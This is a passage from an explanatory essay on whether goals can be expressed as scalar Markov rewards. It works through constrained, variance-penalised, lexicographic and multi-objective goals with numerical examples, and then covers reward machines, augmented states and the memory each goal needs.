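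Independence fails for a common kind of engineering goal. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximise profit while keeping its car's average energy use within a budget. Any option that meets the budget beats any option that doesn't, and among the options that meet it, the more profitable is better. Each option is a pair of expected profit and expected energy saved relative to the budget, with A = (1, 0), B = (5, −1) and C = (0, 2).

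| Option | Expected profit | Expected energy saved | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 5 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The company prefers A to B. But if a coin toss decides whether it gets C or the option it chose, it prefers to choose B, because the energy that C saves makes up for the excess energy that B uses. This violates independence, which requires the company to prefer A in both cases.

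The goal breaks continuity as well. Compare (5, 0), (1, 0) and (0, −1), which the company ranks in that order. A gamble between the first and the last exceeds the budget if the last has any chance at all, which makes it worse than (1, 0). If the last has no chance, the gamble is just (5, 0), which is better than (1, 0). So no gamble between the two is exactly as good as (1, 0). (Bowling and colleagues argue that constrained goals can break both axioms, but they treat the same history as meeting the constraint in one of their examples and violating it in the other.)

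A constrained goal can also require the agent to act at random. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a two-state example. Suppose a robot starts on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right otherwise, and only its first step counts. On the right it earns 1 point and 1 safety credit. On the left it can either stay put and earn nothing, or cross over and earn 1 point but lose 1 safety credit. It has to maximise its average points without letting its average credit fall below zero.

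If the robot never crosses, it averages 0.2 points and 0.2 credits. If it always crosses, it averages 1 point and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 credits, which violates the constraint. The best policy is to cross in a quarter of the runs that start on the left, which gives an average of 0.4 points and exactly 0 credits. This policy also depends on how often the robot starts on the left. If it starts there only 60 per cent of the time, it should cross in two-thirds of those runs, although the situation on the left is the same.

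No scalar reward makes crossing a quarter of the time the only optimal policy. If crossing has reward x and staying has reward y, the expected reward from the left for a robot that crosses with probability q is qx + (1 − q)y. If x and y differ, the best q is 0 or 1. If they are equal, every q is equally good, including q = 1, which violates the constraint.

Assigning safety a value in points does not solve the problem. Let each credit be worth λ points, so that crossing earns 1 − λ. If λ is below 1, the robot always crosses, and if λ is above 1, it never does. At the correct value, λ = 1, crossing and staying tie, so the reward favours neither. Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy wins the same amount on average, so the opponent's strategy gives a player no reason to play at random. The player should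 still play at random, because the opponent could exploit any other strategy.

The comparison suggests letting the penalty for breaking the constraint change during training. The penalty rises when the robot breaks the constraint and falls when the robot meets it with room to spare. In a small simulation by Szepesvári, the policy settled on the right mixture when the penalty adapted faster than the policy, but kept swinging between its two extremes when the penalty adapted more slowly. He notes that nearly all the learning papers he knew that used two speeds had the penalty adapt more slowly, though he had not seen a complete analysis of the faster penalty.

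In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) place constrained tasks in a larger class, which also includes imitating an expert. The goal in each of these tasks is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state and action. They show that no fixed reward on states and actions can express such goals in general, and they recast the problem as a game between the agent and a second player that sets the rewards. The agent maximises a scalar signal throughout training, but the signal changes in response to the agent's policy, so its sum does not measure how well the agent has met the goal. Reward maximisation is therefore a method for reaching the goal, whereas Sutton's sentence requires it to describe the goal.

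A defender of the hypothesis could refuse to allow randomised policies. Szepesvári gives practical reasons for avoiding them, such as accountability when chance decides what each customer sees. Any deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, so the best deterministic policy that meets the constraints is too. Finding that policy may be very hard, though, since even checking whether any deterministic policy can meet the constraints is NP-hard. Szepesvári shows this by taking the problem of whether a round trip through a network of N places can visit each place exactly once, and turning it into a constrained task. The agent gets 1 point whenever it leaves its starting place, with a discount of ½. A deterministic policy returns to the start every N steps, and so makes the round trip, exactly when its value is 1/(1 − ½ᴺ), which two constraints can require.

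A better reply is to question whether anyone's real goal is a constraint on an average, since such constraints are often convenient stand-ins for goals about what actually happens. A company with a thousand taxis and one energy budget cares about the fleet's total consumption, though its goal may look like a constraint on an average. That total is part of a single large history, so the company can assign the history a utility equal to the profit, with a large deduction if the total exceeds the budget. This goal meets all four axioms. For a single robot near people, a constraint on average safety credit is harder to defend, because it lets the robot take a risk today on the grounds that a coin toss might have sent it somewhere safe.

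### Penalties for variance

A goal that subtracts a penalty for variance from the average return also breaks independence. One example is the mean minus twice the variance. A sure 0 scores 0. A fair coin flip between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it also scores 0. Independence requires the two to remain tied when each is mixed equally with a sure 1. Mixing in the sure 0 gives a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, which scores 0. Mixing in the coin flip gives 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, with a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.1875, so this mixture scores 0.375 and is strictly preferred.

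Bowling and colleagues attribute the trouble with variance penalties to temporal indifference and suggest enlarging the state to overcome it. This works for finding an optimal policy. Write G for the total return, k for the size of the penalty and E for the average. The score is

E[G] − k(E[G²] − E[G]²).

The square of an average, E[G]², prevents this from being an expected utility. Let m be the mean return of an optimal policy, and replace E[G]² by 2mE[G] − m². The replacement is never larger, because the difference between them is (E[G] − m)², and the two are equal when E[G] = m. No policy therefore scores higher after the replacement than before, and the optimal policy scores the same, so it is still the best. The new score, apart from a constant, is the expected utility of

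u(G) = (1 + 2km)G − kG².

An agent that tracks its running total can receive this utility as a reward. Take the earlier task in which an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1, with a penalty of 3 times the variance. The best policy always brings the total to 1, so m = 1 and u(G) = 7G − 3G². Totals of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of 0, 4 and 2. An agent that first receives 0 should therefore choose 1 and gain 4, while an agent that first receives 1 should choose 0, because another 1 would lower its utility by 2. The designer must know m beforehand or find it by trial and error.

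However, the reward doesn't reproduce the original goal's ranking. It gives a fair coin flip between 0 and 1 an expected utility of 2, so it ranks the flip above a certain 0, which has an expected utility of 0. The original goal ranks the flip below the certain 0, because the flip scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. No other utility function would reproduce the whole ranking either, because the ranking violates the independence axiom however much the agent remembers. On the strict reading that Bowling and colleagues use, a larger state doesn't make this goal expressible as reward maximisation.

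This goal is also odd. With a penalty of twice the variance, a free ticket that has a 10 per cent chance of paying 1 scores 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, so someone with this goal would turn it down. Hardly anyone is cautious in this way. Variance is probably popular more because it is easy to calculate than because it describes what people want.

The independence axiom rules out some risk-sensitive objectives but not all of them, so Abel and colleagues go too far when they write, in *Three Dogmas*, that it rejects such objectives. They cite the Allais paradox, which does show a real conflict. Many people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with a 75 per cent chance of nothing mixed into both options, so independence rules out this combination of preferences. But someone who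 is cautious because they value each extra unit of money less than the last still maximises expected utility.

Some risk-averse goals do have a Markov reward, such as that of the can robot's owner with an exponential utility. Skalse and Abate conclude that Markov rewards can't express risk aversion modelled by a curved function of the return, but they assume a constant discount below 1, while the owner needs one that varies.

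### Safety before everything else

A goal that gives one concern absolute priority breaks the continuity axiom. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, for example, forbids a robot to injure a human being and takes priority over his other laws. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* states this kind of priority as an axiom called Safety First, under which any lottery with a chance of a certain unsafe outcome is worse than every safe lottery. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel, do nothing or injure someone, in that order of preference. Continuity requires some lottery between delivering and injuring to be exactly as good as doing nothing. No such lottery exists, because any risk of injury makes the lottery worse than doing nothing, and without that risk it is better.

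Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that if preferences meet the three axioms other than continuity, each lottery has a list of expected utilities instead of a single one. A lexicographic comparison then ranks two lotteries by the first entry where their lists differ, as a dictionary orders words.

Hausner's theorem does not fix the length of the list. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows that two entries are enough under Safety First, provided that preferences among safe outcomes are continuous and some safe outcomes are better than others. A safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). The first entry of a lottery's utility is then minus the probability of the unsafe outcome.

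For sequences of events, the paper adds memorylessness. It then obtains an equation like Bellman's for the two entries. If the future has utilities (u₁, u₂), then placing an ordinary event with reward r and multiplier γ before it gives

(u₁, (1 + u₁)r + γu₂).

The factor 1 + u₁ is the probability that the future is safe. It appears because a reward contributes nothing if the run ends in disaster. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 now and no further rewards, but then faces a 10 per cent risk of injuring someone. Its utilities are −0.1 and 0.9 × 10 = 9.

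The paper also proves that an agent with lexicographic rewards has an optimal policy that is deterministic, uses only the current state and is best from every starting point. This is a clear advantage over constrained goals, which the paper attributes to the fact that lexicographic goals satisfy independence. However, the proof assumes that every entry is discounted, and the safety entry in the equation above is not. For tasks with a fixed end, one can still find the best action by working backwards if the state includes the time remaining.

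Most designers would reply with a large penalty. Suppose one route has a 10 per cent risk of injury and earns 1 point if all goes well, while another has two such hazards, a total risk of 19 per cent, and earns 100 points if all goes well. A robot that puts safety first takes the first route. If the designer uses a single reward with a penalty of K for an injury, the routes are worth

0.9 − 0.1K and 81 − 0.19K,

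so any K above 890 makes the robot choose the same route.

In a single finite environment with an end, a large enough penalty always works this way. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference in risk between them and a largest difference in expected reward. If the penalty K exceeds the largest difference in reward divided by the smallest difference in risk, no gain in reward can make up for extra risk. When two policies are equally risky, their expected penalties are equal, so the one with the higher expected reward is better. The best deterministic policy is therefore the same under both goals.

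But the penalty needed depends on the environment. Suppose the robot moves to a building where one route is perfectly safe and earns 1 point, while the other has a 1 in 10,000 risk and earns 100 points. With K = 1,000, the second route is worth about 99.9, so the robot takes it. Preventing this would require a penalty of about 990,000, and a third building might need a larger one. Bowling and colleagues define a goal without reference to an environment, so no single penalty expresses absolute priority in their sense. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

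Even in one environment, no penalty for danger reproduces the full ranking. Suppose two safe routes earn 1 and 2 points, and a third route is dangerous. A robot that takes the dangerous route once in a trillion runs and the 2-point route otherwise ranks below a robot that always takes the 1-point route. But whatever the penalty, if the chance of danger is small enough, the scalar reward ranks the first robot higher.

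Whether that counts against the penalty or the goal is debatable. Two plans almost never carry exactly the same risk, so a robot with an absolute priority would almost never consider anything else. It would take an hour's detour to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk, and it might never leave its charger. People accept small risks whenever they drive to the shops. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* concedes that goals that allow no trade-offs may be less common in practice. Some algorithms for lexicographic goals allow a little slack in the first priority so that the robot can act on its other priorities, but a limit on the average risk is a constraint and brings back the problems with the independence axiom. A large finite penalty may come closer to what most owners want, as long as someone checks its size against the risks in each new environment.

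### Several objectives and one number

Many critics of the reward hypothesis start from the fact that people want several things at once. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Vamplew and colleagues argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), a response to *Reward is enough*, that scalar rewards can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical. This is a strong warning about design, because a designer who combines safety and speed into one number can easily weight them wrongly, but it doesn't show that no correct scalar reward exists.

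Skalse and Abate consider rules that rank policies by their values under each of several reward functions. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. Having several objectives rules out a single reward only when the rule for combining them doesn't amount to fixed weights. A taxi company that values each unit of energy at 2 units of profit, for example, can express both objectives in one reward.

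The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about societies. If every individual and the society maximise expected utility, and the society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, then the society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Harsanyi's proof assumes that all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes are available. Skalse and Abate could not assume this, because an endless task can have infinitely many trajectories and the agent's policies produce only some of the lotteries over them.

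They apply the theorem to four rules and find that each has no scalar reward except in degenerate cases, such as when one objective always has the lowest value. The axioms explain why:

| Rule for ranking policies | Axioms it can break |
|---|---|
| Compare the first objective, and use the next only to break ties | Continuity |
| Compare the lowest of the objectives' values | Independence |
| Count how many objectives reach their thresholds | Independence and continuity |
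| Reach a threshold on one objective, then maximise another | Independence and continuity |

Skalse and Abate conclude that Markov rewards can express almost none of these multi-objective tasks. As with the random lists of acceptable policies, this result covers all possible rules, most of which nobody would choose. The four rules in the table are more worrying because a designer might well want any of them. Skalse and Abate also require the reward to rank every policy correctly.

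A vector of rewards can express more than a single reward. Miura proves that some vector of Markov rewards, with a minimum for each, can separate any chosen set of good deterministic policies from the bad ones, as long as no good policy behaves exactly like a bad one. One way to build such a vector is to include, for each bad policy, a reward function that gives 1 point whenever the agent does something that policy would not do. The bad policy scores 0 and every policy that behaves differently scores more, so a small enough positive minimum excludes only the bad policy.

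For the task of doing each household job once, this takes two reward functions, one for each bad policy. With ten states and four actions, it could take more than a million. A vector of that many reward functions is a list of forbidden policies in another form, so the general result is nearly as trivial as the claim that any single policy maximises some reward. Bowling and colleagues add that the extra expressive power requires violating at least one of their axioms.

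The effect of comparing the lowest values depends on what a designer wants to balance. Suppose a parent's robot has one sweet to give to one of two children. Whichever child it chooses, the other gets nothing, so the lowest expected number of sweets is 0. If it tosses a coin, each child's expected number is ½, so the lowest is also ½. The coin toss is therefore better than either choice under this goal. Under a scalar reward, a coin toss between two options is never better than both, so this goal breaks independence.

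Skalse and Abate define this rule using expected totals, so the best choice need not depend on what each objective has received so far, although they suggest that it may. Szepesvári gives a proof that for any policy with memory, some randomised policy without memory has the same expected visit counts, and therefore the same expected totals. If the robot gives out a sweet every day, tossing a coin each day to choose the child does as well by this rule as alternating between the children.

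Most parents would prefer the robot to alternate, because a run of coin tosses can leave one child well behind. They care about the balance within each run, which they could measure by the number of sweets the less lucky child actually received. This measure is a utility over histories, so it meets all four expected-utility axioms. It breaks only temporal indifference, because the value of giving a child the next sweet depends on how many each child already has.

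## Enlarging the state until the reward is Markov

The parent's robot only needs its state to include which child is ahead and by how many sweets. The parent can then give the robot 1 point for each sweet that goes to the child who is behind and nothing for any other sweet. The points add up to the number of sweets received by the child with fewer, which is what the parent wanted to maximise.

A similar repair works for every goal that satisfies the four expected-utility axioms and violates only temporal indifference, because the state can always include the whole history. The practical question is how little information about the history the state needs to make the reward Markov.

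For Bob's task of doing each job once a day, one bit is enough. Let the evening state record which job Bob did in the morning, so that "evening after a walk" and "evening after vacuuming" are two different states. Alice gives Bob 1 point for an evening job that differs from the morning's and 0 for everything else. With a discount of 0.9, the four ways to spend every day have these values:

| Morning | Evening | Points per day | Value |
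|---|---|---|---|
| walk | vacuum | 1 | 4.74 |
| vacuum | walk | 1 | 4.74 |
| walk | walk | 0 | 0 |
| vacuum | vacuum | 0 | 0 |

Both acceptable routines tie for the highest return, so this reward realises even the equal version of the task. This is possible because the reward for an evening walk can now depend on what Bob did in the morning. The bit also removes the conflict with temporal indifference, since the evening advantage of vacuuming over walking can now depend on the morning's job too. With Alice's figures, that advantage is 0.7 after a morning walk and −0.8 after morning vacuuming, and a discount of 1 works for both morning jobs.

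What Bob needs to remember depends on the task. Suppose Alice also wants him to reverse the order of the jobs each day. He then has to remember something overnight, but one bit recording his latest job is still enough, because he should switch jobs in the evening and repeat the last job in the morning. No fixed memory makes every task expressible, because the enlarged house is another environment with several states and actions, so it has inexpressible tasks too.

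### Pairing the environment with a machine

The general construction uses a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states. It starts in one of them, and at each step its next state is determined by its current state and what has just happened. The new state of the task is the pair (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the machine's.

Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, write the machine's move as q′ = η(q, s′), where s′ is the environment's next state. The probability of reaching the pair (s′, q′) is then

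P(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(q′ | s′, q),

where the last factor is 1 if q′ = η(q, s′) and 0 otherwise. Everything on the right depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so the transitions are Markov. If the reward depends on the past only through q, it is Markov too. Bellman's equation therefore applies to the pairs, and with a discount below 1 some optimal policy needs to know only the current pair.

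In 1996, Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove became the first to study rewards that depend on the whole history, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025). Early work already proposed using finite-state machines for such rewards. Trapasso and colleagues credit Brafman and colleagues (2018) with showing that a task whose reward comes from an automaton is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs of an environment state and an automaton state. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the reward machine, the version now in common use, which is an automaton that outputs a reward at each transition.

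Here is a reward machine for "fetch the key, then open the door":

| Machine's state | Robot reaches the key | Robot reaches the door |
|---|---|---|
| no key | go to "has key", reward 0 | no change, reward 0 |
| has key | no change, reward 0 | go to "done", reward 1 |

Put the robot in the middle of a corridor of three cells, with the key in the left cell and the door in the right one. The run ends when the door opens. There are nine pairs of cell and machine state, but the robot can occupy only five of them. For example, it can't be in the left cell without the key, because it picks up the key on arrival. With a discount of 0.9, Bellman's equation gives these values before the door opens:

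| Cell | Machine's state | Best move | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle | no key | left | 0.81 |
| left | has key | right | 0.9 |
| middle | has key | right | 1 |
| right | no key | left | 0.729 |

The best move in the middle cell depends on the machine's state. A robot that knows only its cell never opens the door if it always moves the same way from the middle. The best it can do is toss a fair coin each time it is there, which earns 0.57 on average, compared with 0.81 for a robot that also knows the machine's state.

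Corazza and colleagues use a richer example, in which an agent has to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then a market, without stepping on a trap. The agent receives a reward only at the market, 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The machine therefore has to track both the agent's progress and which metal it found, which takes five states, including one for the end of the run.

### Running totals

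Other goals require remembering a number, such as a running score. Suppose Bob plays a quiz with a fixed number of rounds, and Alice cares only that he finishes with at least 10 points. In each round he can take 1 point for certain or an even chance of 3 points or nothing. With one round left and 9 points, he should take the sure point. With 7 or 8 points, the sure point would leave him short of 10, so he should gamble. The ranking of the same two futures depends on the past, so temporal indifference fails.

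Adding Bob's running total and the number of rounds left to the state fixes the problem. Alice gives Bob a reward of 1 in the round in which his total reaches 10 and nothing otherwise, so his expected reward is the probability that he reaches the target. Working backwards shows that with two rounds left, he should play safe if he has 8 points, which makes success certain, but gamble if he has 7, which gives him a 75 per cent chance. If the quiz also took points away, Alice would have to subtract 1 from his reward whenever his total fell back below 10.

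Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call such a total the stock and build a general method on it. They credit the idea to Bäuerle and Ott, who used it in 2011 to limit losses in the worst cases, and note that David Kreps had outlined something similar in 1977. The stock can start at minus the target, so that it measures how far the agent still has to go. When the task has a discount γ, a reward r changes the stock c to

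c′ = (c + r) / γ.

Later rewards count for less, so dividing by γ converts the shortfall into the return still needed from the next step onward. Suppose a robot needs a discounted return of 10 with γ = 0.9, and earns 1 point on its first step. Its stock goes from −10 to (−10 + 1)/0.9 = −10, so it still needs a return of 10 from the second step onward. This is consistent, because 1 point per step for ever gives a return of exactly 10. If the robot had earned nothing on the first step, it would now need about 11.1.

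For tasks with a fixed end and no discount, Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their method can maximise the expected value of any utility of the total reward. They contrast this with Marthe and colleagues' (2024) finding that similar methods without the stock can handle only exponential utilities. This fits the earlier example of the can robot's owner, whose exponential caution needed no memory.

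Discounting makes some targets harder to track. With a single target, the agent needs to know only whether the final stock is above zero, and dividing the stock by γ never changes its sign. But if the return has to end up between 10 and 20, the gap of 10 between the two limits also grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, so the agent has to track the number of steps as well as the stock.

Endless tasks raise another difficulty, even when the memory is adequate. In an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, an agent can wait for no reward or take an action that earns 1 point and ends the run. The goal is a discounted return above zero. Acting after a thousand steps achieves this as surely as acting now, so at every step waiting looks as good as acting. An agent that always breaks the tie by waiting never acts and so fails to achieve the goal. Their guarantee for endless discounted tasks therefore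 excludes goals whose utility jumps at a threshold.

The stock also lets a designer change the target without retraining. Ávila Pires and colleagues report that they could make a single trained agent finish the video game Pong with different specific scores by setting the stock.

### Objectives with different discounts

An agent may also need memory because it combines objectives that discount the future differently. Suppose an agent maximises the sum of two objectives, one with a discount of 0.9 and the other with a discount of 0.5. An event that gives each objective 1 point is worth 2 points now. One step later it is worth 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, then 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, then 0.729 + 0.125 = 0.854. So the first step of delay multiplies its value by 0.70, the second by 0.76 and the third by 0.81. The factor rises towards 0.9 as the objective with the 0.5 discount makes up less of the total. Letting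 the discount vary with the transition doesn't help, because every step of waiting is the same transition.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the problem using the example of a person who can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9.

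| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But if the person adds up the two objectives again the next morning, the figures are the same, and playing for one more day looks best. Someone who recalculates every day plays for ever, which is the worst plan in the table. To follow the best plan, they have to remember that they have already played for a day.

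Pitis proves that this problem is general. He makes the same assumptions as Harsanyi, so the objectives must be combined as a weighted sum. He also assumes a form of dynamic consistency in which tomorrow's ranking of plans depends only on tomorrow's state. He concludes that arbitrary objectives cannot always be combined in a way that meets all these conditions, because no combination meets them when the objectives have different discounts.

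The core of the proof compares two futures that differ by Δ₁ under the patient objective and Δ₂ under the impatient one. With equal weights, the sum of the objectives differs by Δ₁ + Δ₂. Adding the same step before both futures changes this difference to 0.9Δ₁ + 0.5Δ₂. A single discount for that step would have to turn the first expression into the second for every pair of futures. But the discount would have to be 0.9 when only the patient objective distinguishes the futures and 0.5 when only the impatient one does.

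Pitis fixes this by adding one number per objective to the state. One way to do this is to store each objective's current weight and multiply it by that objective's discount after every step. On the first day both weights are 1, so play earns 0.5 and work earns 0.3. On the second day the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, so play earns 0.25 and work earns 0.27. Work stays ahead from then on, and an agent that maximises the sum of these rewards follows the best plan.

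This memory makes the agent consistent, but it also binds it to the first day's priorities. Suppose a household robot serves a couple, one partner impatient and the other patient, and the objectives are theirs. After ten days the impatient partner's weight is about 0.001 and the patient partner's is about 0.35, so the robot almost ignores what the impatient partner wants that day. Pitis treats this as a question of fairness between generations and suggests "historical discounting", which gives up some consistency to treat later generations better. So an added memory can represent the summed goal perfectly and still give a result that the people concerned would not accept on day ten.

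### How much memory a goal needs

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, the July 2026 paper on changing tastes, contains a rule for finding the smallest adequate memory in tasks with a fixed end. It merges two histories if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
- The decision-maker values every possible plan equally after either history.
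- The two histories still meet these conditions after any next step that they share.

Each group of merged histories becomes one state of the enlarged task. The paper proves that a recursion like Bellman's holds over these states, and that any other memory for which one holds must also separate the histories that these states separate.

The proof uses six axioms. The decision-maker's ranking must be complete, transitive, continuous and consistent over time, and it must agree with a given value for each finished history. More consumption now must be better if the future is equally good, and the ranking of risky futures must not depend on how much the decision-maker consumes now. A further condition says, roughly, that every risky future has an equally good certain one. Independence is not among these conditions, so the recursion need not be an expected sum of rewards. Alice's preferences would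 also have to satisfy independence for the recursion to yield a reward.

The quiz shows how the merging works. With one round left, Bob fails whatever he does if he has 6 points or fewer, so all those totals can share a state. Totals of 7 and 8 can share another, because the sure point fails from either and the gamble succeeds half of the time. A total of 9 needs a state of its own, and all totals of 10 or more can share one. Four memory states therefore replace the exact score. (The sudden jump in value at 10 points violates the continuity axiom, but the merging rule works here in the same way.)

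The axioms guarantee that a smallest memory exists, but it may still be large. If every detail of the past affects what the decision-maker wants, no two histories can be merged, and the smallest memory is the whole history. The memory is compact when the number of groups of merged histories stays manageable as histories get longer.

For the robot with the sweets, the number of groups has no limit. Suppose it has given the first child m sweets and the second child none. Giving the second child m + 1 sweets is then only as good as giving m, because the first child has only m. If the first child had more than m, the extra sweet would be an improvement. Every possible lead therefore needs its own memory state, so no finite automaton can represent the parent's full ranking.

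A designer who cares only about the best policy can have the robot record much less. The robot can record only whether the children are level or which one is ahead, and treat them as level whenever it gives a sweet to the child who is behind. This record can be wrong after one child gets several sweets in a row. But the most the robot can earn is 1 point for every two sweets, and it earns that by alternating, which is also what the parent wants.

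A memory can also be finite but far too large. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) describes a game in which an agent must visit a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. The agent has to remember which of the two it has visited, which gives four possibilities before it reaches the door. Ten objects in any order would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, whereas ten in a fixed order would give only 11. Engineers often write such tasks as temporal logic formulas and use software to convert them into automata. In the worst case, an automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though Umili and colleagues note that it is often quite small in practice.

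The number of possible discounted totals also grows quickly. Without discounting, twenty rewards of 0 or 1 have only 21 possible sums, but with a discount of 0.9, all 1,048,576 sequences have different sums. Tracking the exact total would therefore require a separate state for each sequence, so an agent has to approximate, for instance by treating similar totals alike.

### Learning with the machine, and learning the machine

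Every extra memory state adds to the number of situations a learner has to explore. A grid of 225 cells with four actions and a ten-state machine has 9,000 combinations of cell, machine state and action. A learner that needs 100 tries to estimate the effect of each combination needs 900,000 tries in total.

Most of this effort is wasted, because the machine does not affect how the robot moves. QR-Max, an algorithm by Trapasso and colleagues, learns the robot's movement and the machine separately. It learns the effects of each of the 900 pairs of cell and action just once, which takes 90,000 tries in this example. The machine's transitions are deterministic, so QR-Max needs to see each of the 2,250 combinations of machine state and cell only once. In experiments on five maps with seven reward machines each, it needed between a tenth and a hundredth as much experience as the methods it was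 compared with.

If the reward machine is known, the agent can also learn more from each step. When the robot reaches the door without the key, it gets no reward, but the machine specifies the reward it would have got with the key. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in a form of Q-learning that updates the estimates for every machine state after each real step.

When designers don't know the machine, the agent has to infer it from experience. A common method is to look for the smallest machine that fits the rewards seen so far, since a large enough machine could memorise every run. Corazza and colleagues point out that this fails when rewards are noisy. If the price of gold varies slightly between visits, a machine with fixed rewards either can't fit the data or grows very large by fitting the noise. They let the machine output a probability distribution over rewards instead. The learner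 then needs only the average reward for each move to find the best policy, although their method also needs a known limit on the noise.

Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, study a related case in which the hidden memory changes the effects of actions rather than the reward. In their simulated gene therapy, an agent moves around a grid with four gene sites. At first, a patient's symptoms get worse with probability 0.75 at each step. Once the agent has visited sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, the symptoms improve with probability 0.75. The agent observes the symptoms but is not told that the order matters.

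In 58 per cent of the test episodes, standard Q-learning, which has no memory, never triggered the change. The new method starts with a machine that has a single state. Whenever an episode contradicts the current machine, a logic solver finds the smallest machine that agrees with all the contradictory episodes stored so far. The method recovered the correct sequence and did as well as a learner that knew the sequence from the start.

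The result depends on prior knowledge, because the researchers told the agent which events could happen only before the change and which only after it, such as a spontaneous recovery. They prove that the method eventually finds a correct machine, provided that each wrong machine can be exposed by some possible episode. Learning a reward machine is easier in one respect, because the agent observes the machine's output, the reward, at every step.

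An agent can't use even a correct machine unless it can recognise the events that change the machine's state. A robot with a camera, for example, has to detect a key or a door from images. Umili and colleagues train a neural network to recognise such events while the agent learns the task, using the known automaton as a guide.

### When only the designer keeps the record

Alice could keep the memory herself and send Bob only the rewards. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, a 2022 paper by Abel and colleagues, takes its title from this kind of problem. Alice's reward is Markov in the enlarged state, but Bob observes only part of that state, so, as Trapasso and colleagues note, his problem is partially observable.

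The effect of hiding the record from the agent depends on the task. Bob can do each job once a day without seeing Alice's bit, because "walk in the morning, vacuum in the evening" requires only the time of day. He may find this routine harder to learn, because while he still chooses his morning job at random, walking and vacuuming in the evening each earn half a point on average. In the corridor with the key, hiding the record does more harm, because even the best policy that uses only the robot's position earns 0.57 instead of 0.81.

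The record of rewards may also be unavailable after training. An ordinary trained policy no longer needs rewards, since it chooses actions from the state alone. But a policy that depends on accumulated reward still needs every reward to update the total, as Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. Measuring those rewards can be expensive. Robots that learn to fold clothes or handle liquids, for example, may need thermal cameras or motion-capture sensors, which a designer would normally leave in the laboratory.

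Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards, but show that using its predictions in place of the actual rewards after training can lead to worse choices. In their example, one of two children, chosen at random, gets 4 sweets in the morning. In the afternoon, the robot gives 4 more to a child of its choice, and its score is the number of sweets the less lucky child ends up with. A robot that knows who got the first 4 always scores 4. A reward model can predict only the average of 2 sweets for each child, so a robot that relies on it picks the wrong child half of the time and scores 2 on average.

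Suppose the robot could instead choose a morning activity that leads to 3 sweets for each child. This is worse than 4 for a robot that will see the rewards, but better than 2 for one that won't. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise designers who expect to lose the reward signal to train the policy on the model's predictions from the start, so it learns to choose the safer option.

They present the need for rewards after deployment as a difference between tasks with several objectives and ordinary reinforcement learning. But the quiz has only one score, and Bob still can't decide whether to gamble in the last round unless he knows how many points he has. The need depends on whether the agent can work out the memory from its own observations. The robot in the corridor can, because it sees when it reaches the key.
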